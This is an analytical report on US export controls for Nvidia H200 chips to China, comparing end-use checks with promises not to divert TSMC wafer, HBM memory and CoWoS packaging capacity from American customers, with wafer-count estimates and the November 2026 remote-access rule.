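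To be useful, a capacity review also has to happen before Nvidia orders the wafers, which may be before anyone has applied for a licence. New H200s take seven or eight months to make, so Nvidia might order the wafers early to deliver quickly once BIS approves. If BIS then refused the licence, Nvidia would be left with finished H200s that it couldn't sell to China, and the American customers would still be waiting for their Blackwells. An end-use check done after the goods arrive can still catch a transfer that the buyer is planning.

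End-use diversion normally involves deception, because somebody told the exporter or BIS that the chips were for one user and gave them to another, whereas American customers can lose manufacturing capacity without anyone lying. TSMC may follow its contracts and Nvidia may fill orders in the sequence it received them, and the American customer still gets a later delivery date. A power cut at a plant or a poor batch of memory could also cause the delay, so the delay alone is weak evidence of diverted capacity.

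BIS has one advantage in enforcing the supply conditions, because the signer is likely to be an American company such as Nvidia, with offices, assets and executives within reach of US law. An end-use violator is usually abroad. BIS can put it on the Entity List and stop future sales, but the chips generally stay where they are. Penalising an exporter does not recover lost production either, although BIS could stop the next shipment. The exporter could offer any finished H200s still in the country to American customers, but they might not want an older chip in place of the one they ordered.

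When evidence is missing from an end-use check, BIS rates the check unverified and puts the company on a watch list. Paragraph (dd) has no equivalent procedure for capacity reviews. If TSMC or a memory maker declined to show BIS its order book, the regulation does not specify whether officials should refuse the licence, attach conditions or accept the exporter's word.

### One sale that passes either test and fails the other

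Suppose BIS licenses Nvidia to sell 6,000 H200s to a Chinese online retailer for product recommendations. TSMC's lines are full, so Nvidia makes the chips with at least 100 wafers that it had planned to use for Blackwells, and an American cloud company receives its Blackwells ten weeks late. An export control officer later visits the retailer's data centre, finds all 6,000 chips, sees that only the retailer's own engineers use them, and recommends a favourable rating. The retailer has done nothing wrong, but Nvidia has broken its promise not to delay American orders.

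Suppose Nvidia fills the same order from stock left over from cancelled American orders. TSMC starts no new wafers, and no American customer waits longer. Four months after delivery, the retailer sells 2,000 of the chips to a military laboratory. Nvidia's sale meets the supply conditions even on the widest reading of "diverted", but the retailer's resale is a serious case of end-use diversion.

Officials could not find the delay in the first version by visiting the retailer, or the transfer in the second by reading Nvidia's order book. The two aims may even conflict. The easiest Chinese buyers to verify are probably large, well-known companies with their own data centres, which also place the largest orders. A licensing officer who considered only end use would have reason to prefer one sale of 100,000 chips to a known buyer over ten small sales to obscure ones, even though the small sales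 might use far less manufacturing capacity.

### A diversion case from the government's records

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to export servers unlawfully to China. Liaw was a co-founder, executive and board member of Super Micro, an American server maker. The indictment alleges that the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro's servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia that stood in as buyers to hide the real destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which co-led the investigation, calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

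The case depends on where the servers went and what the defendants knew. Prosecutors can try to prove both with invoices, shipping records and messages between the people involved. They do not need to show that any American customer waited longer for a server. The alleged crime made no difference to factory capacity, because the servers would have taken the same wafers, memory and packaging if the Southeast Asian companies had been real users.

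### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company can use an American chip without possessing it, by renting time on servers in another country. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrows that position considerably. In the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said the rule's purpose was to bring controls on remote access into line with controls on physical shipment.

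The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the regulations, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the exporter knows that the data centre will give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The threshold is 758 H200s, by the National Law Review's calculation, or four or five of the newest 72-chip Blackwell racks. Splitting the chips among several sites does not avoid the threshold if the sites share computing resources over a network, because BIS adds such sites together.

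"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. Under section 744.24, BIS expects the seller to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether any customers are under Chinese ownership or control. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The seller therefore bears the consequences of missing evidence, as the buyer does when a rating is unverified. BIS could have written a similar presumption into the supply conditions, treating exporters without adequate supplier data as diverting capacity, but it did not.

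The control continues after delivery, so if a data centre installs chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that miss the deadline face restrictions on future exports to them. BIS exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, if the operator files a report. It reviews licence applications for other uses case by case.

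Lawyers disagree with BIS about how new these controls are. BIS maintains in the rule's preamble that an older control already covered chips sent to a data centre where a Chinese company was the exclusive or main remote user. Holland & Knight reports that BIS advises companies that took a narrower view to disclose their violations. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's position contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. If a court agreed that a new law was needed, BIS could lose part of section 744.24 but would keep its power to license physical shipments.

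The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), the reports include the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the transaction date. BIS will learn from them where the chips went, but suppliers do not have to report when the foundry started the wafers or which customers were waiting at the time.

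BIS will judge applications for the five countries by their effect on US national security and foreign policy, the strength of each country's export controls, and its cooperation on enforcement. American supply is not one of these criteria, nor is it a factor under Section 744.24, which depends entirely on who uses the chips. A Japanese cloud company could buy 50,000 Blackwells for Japanese customers without a licence under either provision, even if its order delayed American buyers by six months. But it would need a licence for 758 surplus H200s that no American buyer wanted if it planned to rent them all to a Chinese AI developer.

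## Logic wafers: which chips compete for the same foundry lines

To test the foundry promise in condition (ii), a reviewer needs to know which other chips could have used the lines that make the H200, how many wafers the order takes, and whether TSMC had wafers to spare. Public information covers much of the first two questions, but TSMC holds most of the evidence on which customers got fewer wafers as a result.

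### What "similar node" can mean

BIS did not define "similar node". The definition matters only for chips at about the H200's level or below, since the promise covers more advanced ones anyway. TSMC makes the H200 with 4N, a 4-nanometre process it adapted for Nvidia, and AMD's MI325X with its standard N5 process. If BIS limited "similar" to the exact process, the MI325X would fall outside the clause even though the two chips need the same machines. An exporter could then take AMD's wafers without breaking its promise, which BIS can hardly have intended.

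A test based on process families makes more sense. TSMC's 5-nanometre family includes N5, N4, N4P and Nvidia's custom versions, 4N and 4NP, and TSMC counts its 4-nanometre output as 5-nanometre capacity. According to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, these processes share their core machines for printing, etching and depositing layers. They differ in settings such as temperature and pressure.

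BIS could also judge similarity by shared equipment, which is a wider test. IFP, citing TSMC, puts the overlap in tools between the 4-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes at 85 to 90 percent. The overlap seems to extend to older nodes. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the finance chief described "flexible capacity support" among the 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre nodes. If 7-nanometre tools can help to make 5-nanometre wafers, a 7-nanometre chip could arguably count as "similar". The MI325X itself uses both nodes, because AMD mounts its 5-nanometre compute dies on 6-nanometre dies, which belong to the 7-nanometre family.

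The choice between the two wider tests makes little difference for AI accelerators, because nearly all current ones use the 5-nanometre or 3-nanometre process family. The table follows IFP's March 2026 list.

| TSMC family | Accelerator | Process |
|---|---|---|
| 5-nanometre | Nvidia H200 | 4N |
| 5-nanometre | Nvidia Blackwell | 4NP |
| 5-nanometre | AMD MI325X | N5 |
| 3-nanometre | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 3-nanometre; Nvidia had not said whether it was a custom version |
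| 3-nanometre | AMD MI355X | 3-nanometre |
| 3-nanometre | Google TPU v7, Amazon Trainium3, Microsoft Maia 200 | 3-nanometre |

Blackwell is the H200's closest rival for wafers. The 3-nanometre chips compete with it less directly, through TSMC's decisions about which lines to convert.

### How far and how fast TSMC can convert lines

TSMC can switch a line from H200s to Blackwells without rebuilding it, by starting the next wafers with different masks and adjusting the settings. Once it has begun to pattern a wafer as an H200, that wafer cannot become anything else. An American customer therefore loses the capacity when TSMC starts the H200 wafer, but the shortfall in chips appears months later.

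Converting 5-nanometre lines to 3-nanometre production takes longer. TSMC reported such conversions on all four of its 2026 earnings calls. On the first-quarter call, chief executive C.C. Wei placed the work in Tainan, in southern Taiwan (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). It was still going on in October, according to 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language report with a transcript of that month's call. TSMC has not published how many wafers a month it has moved or how long a conversion takes. It has to install the tools that the two nodes do not share and then requalify the line, which probably takes quarters rather than weeks. The 85 to 90 percent figure also overstates how much output carries over. A 3-nanometre wafer needs more passes through the most advanced lithography machines, so a converted line should turn out fewer wafers.

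IFP argues that sustained H200 production could delay TSMC's conversion of 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre production, reducing the supply of 3-nanometre chips for American customers. It considers this more likely with a long run of orders than a short one, because TSMC plans its output well in advance. Each tool that TSMC converts also leaves less capacity in the 5-nanometre family for H200s and Blackwells to share.

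New plants could not ease the shortage in 2026. On the October call, Wei said volume production was scheduled to start at a new 3-nanometre plant in Tainan in the first half of 2027, at the second Arizona plant in the third quarter of 2027, and at another Tainan plant and one in Japan in 2028.

### The wafers in 100,000 H200s

Nvidia gives the area of the H200's die as 814 square millimetres. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is:

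Dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² / A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's usable diameter and A is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's usable area by A, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. With a 3-millimetre margin that TSMC cannot use, d is 294 millimetres. The first term is then 83.4 and the second is 22.9, which leaves about 60 dies.

Some of those dies will be faulty. The simplest yield model assumes that defects fall at random:

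Share of dies without a defect = e^(−A × D)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre, and A is now 8.14 square centimetres. TSMC does not publish D for 4N, and neither company publishes a yield, so the values of D here are assumptions. If D is 0.1, a plausible figure for a mature process, 44 percent of dies would have no defects.

Nvidia can sell many of the defective dies. The full die has 144 processing blocks and the H200 uses 132, so Nvidia can switch off a few that don't work. If we also assume that defects in half of the die's area can be repaired this way, the usable share rises to 67 percent.

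| Assumption | Usable dies | Good dies per wafer | Wafers for 100,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every die works | 100% | 60 | about 1,700 |
| 0.05 defects per cm², half the area repairable | 82% | 49 | about 2,000 |
| 0.1 defects per cm², half the area repairable | 67% | 40 | about 2,500 |
| 0.1 defects per cm², nothing repairable | 44% | 27 | about 3,800 |

A realistic range is 2,000 to 3,800 wafers. The true number is probably near the lower end, because TSMC has been making this die since 2022 and Nvidia uses imperfect ones. Losses in packaging and final testing would add a few percent. On the same assumptions, the 850,000 H200s that CNAS estimated the cap would allow would need about 17,000 to 32,000 wafers, or 14,000 if every die worked.

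TSMC does not publish its 5-nanometre output, but estimates IFP collected put its 3-nanometre capacity at 140,000 to 200,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. The 5-nanometre family earned TSMC almost as much as 3-nanometre in the third quarter, and its wafers are cheaper, so its output is probably at least as large. If it is 140,000 wafers a month, 100,000 H200s would take a little over half a day of production, and 850,000 would take four or five days.

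That is a small share of TSMC's output but could still be a large loss for one customer. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 contains two dies, each roughly the size of the H200's, so the wafers for 100,000 H200s could instead be used for around 50,000 B200s, if there were enough memory and packaging to finish them.

### How tight the lines were in 2026

TSMC comments on demand every quarter and reports each node's share of its wafer revenue, but it does not publish utilisation, lead times or prices for individual nodes.

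TSMC forecast in January that its overall utilisation rate would rise moderately over the year. Its finance chief reported in April that the first-quarter rate had been higher than expected, and in July that the rate had risen again. These averages include older nodes, where demand for consumer products was weak, so they understate how full the advanced lines were. IFP cites industry sources who expected the 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines to be fully booked until at least mid-2026.

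In November 2025, Wei said that demand was about three times capacity. CNAS applied his remark to advanced nodes in general, but according to IFP he was talking about 3-nanometre wafers. The remark is therefore direct evidence about Vera Rubin and Google's TPUs, but only indirect evidence about the H200's lines.

Other estimates of the gap are much lower. On TSMC's July earnings call (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), a Deutsche Bank analyst said that he and his colleagues had assumed demand at 3 nanometres and below was 30 to 50 percent above supply. Wei declined to give a number, saying only that the gap was very big.

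Wafers may not have been the scarcest input all year. In January, TSMC's managers named wafer supply as the main bottleneck for AI, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary and transcript of the earnings call. By July, Wei also said that a shortage of packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth.

The revenue figures are the best public evidence on the 5-nanometre family.

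| Quarter | TSMC revenue, billion dollars | 5-nanometre share of wafer revenue | 3-nanometre share | 2-nanometre share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 33.7 | 35% | 28% | Not reported |
| Q1 2026 | 35.9 | 36% | 25% | Not reported |
| Q2 2026 | 40.2 | 33% | 30% | 3% |
| Q3 2026 | 46.7 | 28% | 33% | 8% |

Total revenue also includes packaging and masks, so multiplying it by these shares overstates each node's revenue but still shows the trend. By this estimate, the 5-nanometre family earned about $13 billion in each of the first three quarters of 2026, while 3-nanometre revenue rose by roughly 70 percent between the first and the third. Blackwell was in heavy demand throughout, so a lack of orders is unlikely to explain the flat 5-nanometre figure, which fits better with full lines that TSMC was gradually converting.

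TSMC could still increase its supply somewhat in 2026. It raised its forecast for that year's revenue growth from close to 30 percent in January to about 44 percent in October. Higher prices and a shift toward more expensive products may explain some of the increase, but TSMC was also getting more wafers out of its existing plants. IFP's description of 2026 supply as almost totally inelastic, meaning that higher demand could hardly increase output, therefore looks a little too strong.

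The extra output helps an exporter's case only if the export order caused it. Wei said in both April and July that TSMC was doing everything it could to increase output, so American customers would probably have taken the additional wafers as well.

Price changes are harder to establish. In January TSMC called its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic", and in July Wei ruled out sudden fourfold or fivefold increases, saying his customers could not survive them. IFP cites reports that some customers offered double the normal price to secure supply. If TSMC charges less than the market would bear, customers want more wafers at its price than it can supply, and it has to allocate them by something other than price.

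### How TSMC allocates wafers

Allocation starts with forecasts. TSMC said in January that it now works with customers at least two to three years ahead, and that cloud companies, which are mostly its customers' customers, also ask it directly for capacity. Wei said in July that he believes each customer's figure, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives tend to be ambitious. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate, and checks the progress of data centres so that its chips do not end up in storage. By October it was sending teams to inspect construction and power supply at American sites.

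A customer's unmet request is weak evidence of a lost chip, so a reviewer who added up every unmet request from American companies would overstate the harm, perhaps by a lot. TSMC's adjusted estimates would be a better guide.

Large customers then commit money to back their forecasts, sometimes paying in advance. Nvidia reported $50.3 billion of commitments for manufacturing, supply and capacity in a filing for the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to IFP. These commitments reserve capacity but mostly do not specify which chips will be made. Customers place purchase orders for particular chips much later, so a reviewer would learn little about what an export displaced from a reservation agreement, and much more from the wafer orders and any changes to them.

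Nvidia reportedly switched H200 capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin (Wang, *Nvidia halts China-bound H200 production, shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*), which shows how flexible capacity reservations can be. IFP treats the switch as direct evidence that the inputs for China-bound H200s would otherwise have gone to American customers. The evidence is weaker for logic wafers, because the two chips use different process families and TSMC could not have started Rubin wafers on an H200 line immediately.

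For a higher fee, foundries will also move a customer's batch of wafers, called a hot lot, to the front of the queue at each machine. A hot lot uses no more wafers than an ordinary one, but it delays the batches behind it. An exporter that paid for priority on a Chinese order could therefore delay American chips without reducing the number that TSMC makes. This would breach the no-delay promise if the late chips were the exporter's own, but the foundry promise might not apply.

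Wei said in April that TSMC does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites" among customers. In July he said the company works with them to allocate wafers and balance the supply of general-purpose processors, graphics processors and other accelerators, which all use the same kind of advanced process. The two statements are compatible, but the second means TSMC helps decide which kinds of chip get made, as well as how many wafers each customer receives.

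### What a reviewer can check, and what only TSMC knows

A reviewer can find the H200's node and die size in Nvidia's specifications and calculate the number of wafers needed to within the range above. Nvidia could narrow that range by supplying its actual yield and wafer orders. None of this requires judging what would have happened without the export.

It is harder to determine who would otherwise have received the wafers. IFP separates two cases. If Nvidia made the H200s with capacity it had already reserved, it gave up some of its own Blackwell or Rubin production, and its planning records should show the change. If Nvidia obtained extra capacity for the Chinese order, another TSMC customer lost that capacity, and Nvidia may not be able to identify that customer.

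Even TSMC's books might not show whether that customer's chips were for American end users. Broadcom orders wafers on Google's behalf, so the customer named on an order is not always the end user. The wafers might also have been used for phone chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which IFP cites, expected AI chips to take about 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026, leaving the rest for customers such as Apple and Qualcomm. Many of the phones that use their chips are sold outside the United States.

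IFP concludes that the scarce inputs would "almost certainly" have served American customers, partly because roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. The argument is strong for hundreds of thousands of chips taken together, but for a single licence it gives only a probability. BIS would need TSMC's order book to establish more than that.

Chips already in stock use no new wafers. IFP cites a report that Nvidia held 700,000 H200s in late 2025.

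Nvidia reportedly produced another 250,000 chips between early January and early March 2026, and their status is less clear. IFP treats them as new production that probably took capacity from American customers. But wafer processing and packaging together take at least four months, so a chip finished in early March would have started as a bare wafer by early November, before President Trump announced in December that he would allow the sales. Nvidia may have ordered the wafers hoping the policy would change, or it may have used dies it already had in stock, in which case the chips took up memory and packaging in 2026 but no wafers. The wafer start dates, which both Nvidia and TSMC should have, would show which happened.

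## Memory and packaging: the inputs the rule does not name

An H200 built with a processor die from stock still uses new memory and packaging, and suppliers of both reported shortages throughout 2026. Condition (ii) mentions neither input, so the foundry promise covers them only if "global foundry capacity" means more than wafer production.

### How memory makers turn wafers into stacks

Memory makers build HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. They etch thousands of vertical holes through each die and fill them with copper to form through-silicon vias (TSVs), which carry signals and power up the stack. They then grind the wafers thin, cut out the dies and bond eight or twelve of them (an "8-high" or "12-high" stack) on top of a base die, which connects the stack to the processor. According to IFP, taller stacks need thinner dies but use the same grinding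 and bonding equipment, so makers can change the mix of heights without rebuilding their lines.

By the industry's usual rule of thumb, a gigabit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabit of ordinary DRAM. The TSVs and the wide connection to the processor take up space that could otherwise hold memory cells. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer had a 99 percent chance of bonding properly, about 92 percent of 8-high stacks would work, and 89 percent of 12-high ones. A maker that assigns more wafers to HBM therefore gives up much more memory for servers and phones than it gains in HBM.

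### Which accelerators compete for the same stacks

The H200 uses six 8-high stacks of HBM3E, the generation that was standard in 2025. IFP lists three other accelerators that use the same kind of stack: Nvidia's B200, AMD's MI325X and Google's TPU v7. It calls this "unit rivalry", because every stack that goes into an H200 leaves one fewer for the others. Nvidia can make this trade-off alone by putting stacks it has already bought into a different product.

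Newer chips compete with the H200 for memory less directly. Nvidia's later Blackwell, the B300, uses 12-high HBM3E, and Vera Rubin uses the next generation, HBM4. Neither can use the H200's stacks, but a memory maker may use the same wafers and tools to make all three kinds of stack. IFP calls this "capacity rivalry". It found that SK Hynix and Micron each used the same DRAM process for HBM3E and HBM4 dies, while Samsung used a different one for HBM4. All three form TSVs for both generations with much the same equipment.

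Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, reached the opposite conclusion in *Export Controls: National Security Tool or Industrial Policy Lever?*, a CSIS commentary. He argued that the H200 and Vera Rubin have separate supply chains, with different nodes, packaging and memory, so Nvidia can make both without a trade-off. He is right that the finished inputs are not interchangeable. But he does not discuss Blackwell, the H200's closest rival, or the equipment that memory makers use across generations. He also wrongly names TSMC, which does not make HBM, as the source of the H200's memory.

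Howell's argument became somewhat stronger during 2026, as more American orders moved to newer memory. In *SK hynix Announces 3Q26 Financial Results* (2026), SK Hynix expected its HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both volume and revenue in the fourth quarter. If fewer American chips use 8-high HBM3E, the case for diversion depends more on what memory makers would do with the wafers.

IFP's argument relied on SK Hynix and Micron holding close to 80 percent of the HBM market, a mid-2025 figure. By October 2026 the bank Nomura put SK Hynix's share at nearly half, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), a Romanian report based on Reuters. Bernstein analysts estimated that Samsung's HBM revenue had passed SK Hynix's in the third quarter. These estimates are hard to reconcile, but if Samsung is gaining, a larger share of the world's HBM4 comes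 from a DRAM process that does not also make HBM3E.

### Long contracts and sold-out output

When IFP published its report in March 2026, memory makers typically settled volumes and prices six to twelve months ahead. All three had said their 2026 output was sold out, and Micron had said it could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand.

By October SK Hynix was selling much further ahead. It had signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers, typically for five years, covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The price follows the market within a range that the two sides set in advance. Customers also put down deposits, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026), a Korean report on the company's earnings call. SK Hynix had already finished negotiating HBM volumes and prices for 2027.

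SK Hynix told analysts that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). That claim includes volumes still under negotiation, so not all of that supply is under contract. The company also said customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. Like TSMC's customers, they may have been asking for more than they needed. SK Hynix said it reviews customers' finances and the readiness of their other suppliers before deciding how much to invest.

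SK Hynix's prices are better evidence of scarcity than its customers' requests. The company does not publish a price per stack, but its operating profit reached 80 percent of revenue in the third quarter, and the average price of its DRAM rose by more than 25 percent in three months. It also expected higher HBM4 prices in 2027 to narrow the gap between HBM and conventional DRAM. Higher HBM prices could narrow that gap only if conventional DRAM currently earns more, presumably per wafer.

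If Nvidia cancelled an H200 order, SK Hynix might use the wafers for server memory instead of HBM. An American cloud company might still benefit, but it would receive memory modules rather than accelerators. This complicates IFP's conclusion that the H200's inputs would almost certainly have gone to American AI chips.

There is also good evidence that memory limited how many accelerators designers could build. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), a Chinese report on the same call, relays the company's explanation that some customers wanted 8-high stacks instead of 12-high ones because they could get more stacks from the same total quantity of memory and so build more accelerators. Buyers would hardly accept shorter stacks for this reason if processors or packaging were much scarcer than memory.

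Samsung and SK Hynix were adding capacity, mainly for HBM4, the newer generation. IFP reported that Samsung planned to increase its HBM capacity by nearly 50 percent, to around 250,000 wafers a month, by the end of 2026. SK Hynix expected its new M15X plant to be running at full capacity by the end of the year, but still forecast a general memory shortage through 2030.

Chinese companies also compete for memory by buying it directly, which the H200 certification does not cover. Korean media reported in October that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were seeking long-term contracts for server memory with Samsung and SK Hynix, some lasting until 2035. Those contracts would use DRAM wafers that could otherwise supply American customers, but paragraph (dd) applies only to a company seeking a licence for AI chips.

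### The memory in 100,000 H200s

Each H200 uses six memory stacks of eight DRAM dies, so 100,000 H200s need 600,000 stacks and 4.8 million DRAM dies, not counting base dies.

Converting dies to wafers requires assumptions about die size and the share of dies that end up in a working stack. An HBM3E stack covers roughly 11 by 11 millimetres, so the DRAM dies are probably close to 121 square millimetres. The formula used above for logic wafers then gives about 500 dies per wafer. Makers do not publish the share that end up in a working stack, so the second line of the table assumes two-thirds.

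| Assumption | DRAM wafers for 100,000 H200s | DRAM wafers for 850,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Every die ends up in a working stack | about 9,600 | about 82,000 |
| Two-thirds of dies end up in a working stack | about 14,400 | about 122,000 |

An H200 uses several times more memory wafers than logic wafers, although each memory wafer is cheaper to make. The memory wafers for 100,000 H200s would occupy Samsung's planned HBM lines for one to two days. Those for the full Chinese allowance, which CNAS estimates at 850,000 chips, would occupy the lines for ten to fifteen days.

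### The three kinds of CoWoS

The two main steps of CoWoS are chip-on-wafer, which fixes the parts to interposers that are still joined in a larger wafer, and wafer-on-substrate, which bonds each finished assembly to its substrate. TSMC offers three variants, which differ mainly in the interposer:

- CoWoS-S uses a single sheet of silicon. The H200, AMD's MI355X and Google's TPU v7 use this variant.
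- CoWoS-L uses an organic layer with small silicon bridges set into it where dies need dense connections. Blackwell and Vera Rubin use it.
- CoWoS-R uses organic wiring layers without the silicon bridges, and suits products that need less dense connections.

According to IFP, the variants share equipment for bonding dies, cutting them apart and attaching substrates, but need different equipment to make the interposers. TSMC can therefore move only part of a CoWoS-S line to CoWoS-L. It has done this on a large scale. In early 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced plans to convert CoWoS-S capacity for Blackwell. In *Morgan Stanley*, an article on the technology site Wccftech, Saleem reported that analysts thought Nvidia was taking over CoWoS-S capacity that AMD and Broadcom no longer needed and converting it. The research firm DIGITIMES forecast that CoWoS-L would make up 75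 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity by the end of 2026.

Packaging capacity is mainly moving away from CoWoS-S, the variant the H200 uses. IFP suggests that sustained H200 orders could encourage TSMC to keep CoWoS-S lines that it would otherwise convert for Blackwell and Rubin. That would reduce the capacity available for those chips, but reviewers could detect it only by comparing TSMC's conversion schedule before and after the Chinese order.

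### Who gets the packaging lines

TSMC's packaging lines remained full all year. In July, C.C. Wei described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, Chen reported that the shortage continued and that TSMC was adjusting how it divided capacity among customers (Chen 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

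Estimates of TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity vary, partly because some are averages for a year and others are targets for December. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, gave a target of 125,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cited an industry estimate of more than 106,000 for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) cited Taiwanese press reports of 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. None of these figures comes from TSMC's accounts.

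TSMC cannot add packaging lines quickly enough to offset a particular export order. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, put delivery times for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more, about as long as it takes to make an H200 from bare silicon. Building chips in America does not yet avoid the problem because, according to TecnoAndroid, TSMC flies wafers from its Arizona plant to Taiwan for packaging.

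In a spring 2026 note, the bank Morgan Stanley gave the most detailed public estimate of how customers divide this capacity. It expected Nvidia to use 875,000 CoWoS wafers during the year, or 59 percent of the total, followed by Broadcom with 290,000 and AMD with 130,000. That puts the total at about 1.5 million wafers, including work done outside TSMC, and leaves roughly 190,000 for everyone else. The table shows where the bank expected Nvidia's wafers to go.

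| Packager | CoWoS-L | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 650,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Amkor | None | 75,000 | 60,000 |
| ASE and its subsidiary SPIL | None | None | 30,000 |

These entries add up to 845,000 wafers, not 875,000, and the note does not explain the difference. The bank's forecasts have also changed a lot. In July 2025 it expected Nvidia to need only 595,000 wafers in 2026 (SemiMedia, 2025). By August 2026 it expected AMD's share to rise and Nvidia's to fall in 2027 (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). Reviewers could use such estimates to decide which companies to question, but not to measure the effect of a single licence.

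In the table, Amkor was due to do nearly four-fifths of Nvidia's CoWoS-S work, the kind the H200 needs. IFP's industry sources also said that Amkor was packaging most of the H200s for China, under an agreement to use TSMC's technology. If so, those chips put much less pressure on TSMC's own packaging lines than one would expect from their number.

But Amkor's lines and TSMC's are not wholly separate. Morgan Stanley had expected Amkor to package 30,000 CoWoS-S wafers for Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs. In the spring note, the bank reassigned all of them to TSMC. This suggests that a customer can take the same work to either company, in which case an H200 order at Amkor could lengthen the queue at TSMC. The bank gave no reason for the change in the table, so it does not prove that Nvidia's Chinese orders pushed Broadcom out.

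TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026) cited a Korean report that TSMC would outsource more of the chip-on-wafer step to OSATs such as ASE. TSMC had previously outsourced mainly the simpler wafer-on-substrate step.

### The packaging in 100,000 H200s

The H200's dimensions give a fair estimate of how many fit on a CoWoS wafer, a figure that neither Nvidia nor its packagers publish. The interposer must carry an 814-square-millimetre processor and six memory stacks of about 121 square millimetres each, a total of 1,540 square millimetres. With gaps between the parts, it probably measures about 1,700 square millimetres, or roughly 50 by 34 millimetres.

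A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 28 packages of that size in a straight grid. The formula for dies per wafer gives 24, but it overstates the waste at the edge for such large pieces. Making 100,000 H200s therefore takes about 3,600 wafers at 28 packages per wafer, or about 4,400 at 24 per wafer if 5 percent of packages fail.

That order is about one day of TSMC's output at the monthly capacities estimated above. At Amkor, it would fill Nvidia's share of the lines for two to three weeks if Morgan Stanley's 75,000 CoWoS-S wafers are spread evenly over the year.

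Chinese customers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to IFP. By the same calculation, packaging two million would take 71,000 to 88,000 wafers, a range that includes the 75,000 Morgan Stanley allotted to Amkor. This may be coincidence, but it would also fit a plan to package most of the Chinese order there. Nvidia's booking records would show whether such a plan existed.

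Final testing is one step where the H200 takes less capacity than its rivals. Tom's Hardware reported that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Nvidia's previous generation, which includes the H200.

### Does "foundry capacity" include packaging or memory?

The strongest argument for a narrow reading is the ordinary meaning of the words. Packaging lines do not have nodes in the way that wafer plants do, so a clause about "similar node" chips seems to concern wafer plants. The Bureau of Industry and Security also named HBM in the technical notes to the same paragraph, when explaining how to measure memory bandwidth, so it could have named HBM in the supply condition too. Its 2025 rule on due diligence by chipmakers distinguishes foundries from packaging companies (OSATs), which is further evidence that it could have named packagers here.

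Fairness to the exporter also supports the narrow reading. Knowingly signing a false certification is an offence, and courts usually interpret unclear penal rules in favour of the accused. An exporter that read "foundry" in its usual sense could reasonably say it had no warning that the term included a Korean memory plant.

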